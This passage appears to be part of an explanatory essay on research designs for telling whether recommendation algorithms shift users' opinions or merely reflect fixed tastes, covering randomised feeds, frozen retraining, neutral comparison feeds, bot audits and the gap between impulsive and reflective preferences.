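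Researchers can test for path dependence by randomising users' early recommendations. Random assignment makes the groups' initial tastes alike on average, whereas researchers who only observe users cannot tell which of them began with the same tastes. However, the difference between group averages will understate how much early recommendations can change where a reader ends up. In the worked case by Rossi and colleagues, the same reader's opinion can end up at 0.60 or −0.30. If a few early articles raised the chance of the higher end point from 40 to 60 per cent, the group averages would differ by 0.18, only a fifth of the distance between the two end points. Researchers should therefore examine the distribution of opinions within each group as well as the averages.

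A lasting difference between the groups' feeds would not show that tastes had changed, because a system that never corrects its early estimates would keep the feeds different anyway. People also arrive with habits from other platforms, which could dilute the treatment. And if they follow accounts from their first recommendations, those accounts could keep the feeds different even after the recommender stops using its early data. The celebrity-video experiment in China came close to this test, since about one extra video per user altered feeds for eight weeks, but nobody measured the users' tastes separately.

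Stopping retraining would not stop drift immediately. If engineers froze the feed in the Rossi model when 75 per cent of its articles were at +1, the reader's opinion would keep moving until it settled at 0.40. If the feed kept learning, it would show 95 per cent +1 articles and the opinion would settle at 0.60. Freezing the feed would therefore reduce the total change in the model, but researchers who expected drift to end immediately might wrongly conclude that retraining had no effect.

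A frozen recommendation model gets worse at handling new posts and events, so users might leave or lose interest for reasons unrelated to polarisation. Engineers could limit this by freezing only each user's profile and still updating the model on new items, though those updates would let other users' choices affect the frozen feeds. The test also needs a comparison group whose feeds keep adapting to them, because habits can narrow without recommendations, as they did among simulated shoppers and listeners who never took one.

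Returning people to a neutral feed is an easy test to run, but the results can be hard to interpret. If their opinions do not change, either the earlier feed never affected them or its effect is permanent. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm on shifted some opinions, but turning it off did not shift them back. A better design would randomly assign new users to a learning feed or a neutral one, then switch half of the learning group to the neutral feed. If the learning feed had a permanent effect, both halves would differ from the people who never had it. If the feed did not change people's preferences, all three groups would hold the same opinions on average.

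A neutral feed is hard to find. A random feed moves the reader in the Rossi model from 0.30 to 0.15, and in some models a shared stream of random messages splits the population into camps. A chronological feed keeps the accounts people already follow, and simulated users formed echo chambers even without a personalised recommender. Researchers should therefore try more than one comparison feed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling, so outside researchers could pay people to switch to it.

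A platform could compare what users see with what they choose by putting a few random items at random positions in every feed. In the worked example, the user clicks on 70 per cent of congenial items and 30 per cent of the others. If the user still clicks on random items at those rates a year later, but the feed has gone from 50 to 80 per cent congenial, the feed has narrowed without a change in the user's taste. If the rates for random items have become 80 and 20 per cent, the user's taste has probably changed. Comparison with a control group whose feed does not learn from their clicks would show whether the feedback loop was responsible.

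This comparison is easy to misread without randomly selected items. A higher click rate on political videos may mean that the system has become better at picking them, and some people click because a post makes them angry. The available content also affects the comparison. In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, for example, X's two feeds drew on different pools of posts.

Auditors can test the algorithm's contribution by training bots on partisan videos and recording what the feed then recommends. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) describes four possible patterns. A static algorithm returns the mix that the user chose. A symmetrically polarising algorithm shows each side more and more of its own content, while an asymmetrical one does this more for one party's users. A biased algorithm moves everyone's recommendations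 towards the same party. The audit found a tilt towards Republican content, but it could not test whether the videos changed people's opinions because bots have none.

Outsiders can sometimes run their own feed. *Paper Skygest*, for example, recommends academic papers on the social network Bluesky. Its developers store what several other algorithms would have recommended to each user, along with public likes and reposts (*Paper Skygest*, 2026). A similar feed for political news could support most of these tests without a large platform's help. The developers warn that Bluesky's users may be unusual and that people in different test groups can influence one another. Competing algorithms may also learn from each other's data, which makes them harder to compare.

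### When people's own preferences disagree

Fixed preferences are a clear alternative explanation to the feedback loop only if each person has a single set of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might assume the guest wants more and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl somewhere else.

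In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, there is a fixed chance that the reflective self has had enough. But if the item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one, so the reflective self can end the session only after an item without that appeal.

Suppose each wanted item is worth 1.5 to the reflective self, later items are worth nothing, and the time spent on any item would be worth 1 elsewhere. Each wanted item then brings a net gain of 0.5, and each later item a net loss of 1. These invented sessions show the consequences.

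| | Wanted items | Further items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More compulsive content | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More worthwhile content | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish the two improvements, because both lengthen the session from 11 items to 14. If the content became more compulsive and the user watched six further items, the net value would fall to −1 and the reflective self would stop visiting, so engagement would rise for a while and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the error comes from treating behaviour as preference, not from a conflict over profit.

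In the worked example, the user's 70 per cent of congenial clicks on a balanced feed may likewise reflect impulse as well as considered wishes. If the user would, on reflection, prefer an even mix, their reading on the tilted feed is 40 points away from what they want, but algorithmic learning accounts for only 20 of those points.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to put together a news feed for an invented person, they chose more reliable posts than an engagement-based feed contained. The study helps to explain how people experience this gap but not how common it is, since the researchers analysed only 20 interviews and had excluded four other people who showed no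 gap.

People's later tastes are not a safe standard either, because approval after the fact cannot show which feed suited the reader at the start. The reader in the Rossi model who ends up at 0.60 might sincerely approve of a feed full of +1 articles, but the same reader at −0.30 would approve of the opposite feed.

Researchers can compare a learning feed with a counterfactual feed to measure how much the learning feed changed people's opinions, without deciding which of their preferences are the real ones. They do need to decide that before calling the change a benefit or a harm, or claiming that a feed merely gave people what they wanted.

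Asking people which feed they prefer does not separate the algorithm's contribution from their own preferences. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in September 2026, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones.

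Fixed preferences could explain this difference, since people who enjoy algorithmic feeds have a reason to use social media more. But heavy users may have grown to like what they see every day, or they may follow so many accounts that they need a filter. To distinguish these explanations, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after a long period on a randomly assigned feed.
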